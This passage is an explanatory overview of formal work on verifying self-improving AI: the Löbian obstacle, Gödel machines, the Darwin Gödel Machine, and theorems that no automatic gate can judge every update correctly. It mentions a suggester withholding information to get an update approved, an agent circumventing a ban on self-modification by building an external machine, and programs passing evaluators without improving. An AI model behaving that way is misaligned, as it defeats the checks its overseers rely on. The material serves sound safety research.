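A critic in the comments on the post agreed that research has to start somewhere but doubted that it should start with this model. The critic argued that one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it weights positions according to which weightings win more games. If there are ten billion possible models, the critic said, work on any one is unlikely to be relevant. The reply was that a formal model at least lets one say exactly what fails when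 an assumption changes.

Separating the suggester from the verifier is safe with proofs, because a valid proof remains valid whatever else the suggester knows. It can fail with probabilities if the suggester withholds information. Suppose the agent accepts any bet with an expected value of at least $20, and a bet on a coin toss pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The verifier calculates an expected value of $30 and approves the bet, even if the suggester already knows that the coin landed on tails and the bet is worth only $10.

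Another participant argued that the Löb problem has little bearing on humans, who are intelligent but do not rewrite themselves much. The same might be true of an AI with a fixed outer level, where the learning algorithm or verifier never changes but everything inside that level could change and become very capable. The verifier would still check each action, but the agent would not have to prove that keeping the verifier is a good idea, so it would not need line 3.

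A rule in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper requires actions on the outside world to lead to the goal, and internal changes to leave the agent in a state where it will take only actions that satisfy the rule. The rule avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it needs a clear boundary between the agent and the world. An agent forbidden to make some change to its own code might build an external machine that makes the change. Demski and colleagues want tiling results even for systems thought to be unable to modify themselves, in case they can.

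The strict form of the obstacle applies to agents that require a proof before they act, and no theorem described so far extends it to systems that learn from data. The argument about the button is more general because it applies to any agent that trusts its later self and repeatedly faces the same situation.

### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* (2003) is the best-known design that requires proof. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a version of their suggester and verifier in which the default is to continue as the same machine.

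The machine encounters the obstacle when it considers a successor that uses the same theory, but it also has a problem when it compares a rewrite with staying as it is. To prove that the rewrite is strictly better, it has to show that its present self would do worse. If its theory were inconsistent, its present self could prove anything, and the suggester might happen to find a proof that leads to the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, because its theory cannot prove its own consistency. So it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

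The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, drops the requirement of proof. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, such as the tools it uses to edit files, while its underlying language model stays fixed. The agent tests each new version on programming tasks. Versions that work go into an archive and can serve as starting points for later ones, so a mediocre version may still lead to a good one. The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

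This approach uses a finite set of tests to judge whether the new agent is better. No theory has to prove its own soundness, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. However, a test can pass an agent that is no better or reject one that is, and the theorems that follow concern how far any automatic check could avoid these errors.

### No automatic gate is always right

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a *gate*, a program that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. It could be a set of tests, an automated reviewer or a model trained to score results. They want a gate that is *sound* (it accepts only improvements) and *complete* (it accepts every improvement).

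They measure the quality of a program p with a simple score J(p), which is 1 if p outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 if it outputs something else or never stops. Replacing p by q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). Their first theorem is that no gate V is both sound and complete.

The proof uses the agent that does the opposite of what a predictor outputs. Let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V on p and its own code, then outputs 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects q. V therefore either accepts q when q is no improvement on p or rejects q when q is an improvement.

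Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques are classical and that, once p is fixed, the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The result applies to any score that depends only on what a program computes and takes at least two comparable values. Their proof also gives a specific program on which a given gate fails, and they see this as a formal counterpart of systems that learn to satisfy their evaluator without improving.

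The second theorem shows that an easier task is also impossible. Instead of judging every update, the gate receives the code of a program that lists proposals and has to return one improvement whenever the list contains any. By the recursion theorem, there is a list that consists of a program q followed by endless copies of p, where q can use the code of the list. Program q outputs 0 if the search selects q, and 1 if the search selects anything else or stops without selecting a program. If the search selects q, then q is not an improvement. Otherwise, q is the only improvement on the list, and the search has failed to return it.

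No gate that flips coins and always stops can keep its probability of error to at most ⅓ on every update. If one could, a program without randomness could go through the gate's finitely many possible sequences of coin flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the update if this is at least ½. That program would be a sound and complete gate, contrary to the first theorem. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to construct, but q still exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because they are about gates that are entirely computable.

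Each requirement is easy to meet separately. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate like the Gödel machine's, which accepts an update only with a proof in a fixed sound theory, is also sound. We can see this from outside, but the Gödel machine itself cannot prove it. Such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. An algorithm can list the updates that have proofs, so if only finitely many improvements were missing, we could add them and get a list of all improvements, which no algorithm can produce.

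These worst-case theorems assume that programs may run for any length of time, that a proposed program may run the gate on itself, and that the gate must be right about every proposal. They do not show that any particular system's gate fails or that self-improvement is impossible. The proof assistant Lean has checked both theorems and a third that gives a positive result.

For the third theorem, let the bounded score of a program be 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and suppose that the number of proposals and the time for producing each one are also limited. A search can then run every proposal up to the limit and return one with a higher bounded score whenever one exists. The program q is no longer an obstacle, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes longer than the limit for a single program, so q runs out of time and scores 0. A slow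 predictor avoids the same kind of obstacle when the agents it predicts have to act quickly.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems work within limits of this kind. But the guarantee holds only for the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall while the bounded score rises. Suppose there are six tasks, and a program's true score is the number it solves in any amount of time. Its bounded score is the number it solves within the limit. Consider four versions, each replacing the one before:

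| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each new version quickly solves one of the tasks that the previous version solved slowly, but no longer solves another of them. A gate that is perfect for the bounded score accepts every change, and after three changes the program has lost half of its ability. None of the four programs refers to itself or to the gate. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time. They leave open how quickly the true score can fall if the proposals adapt to the schedule of these tests.
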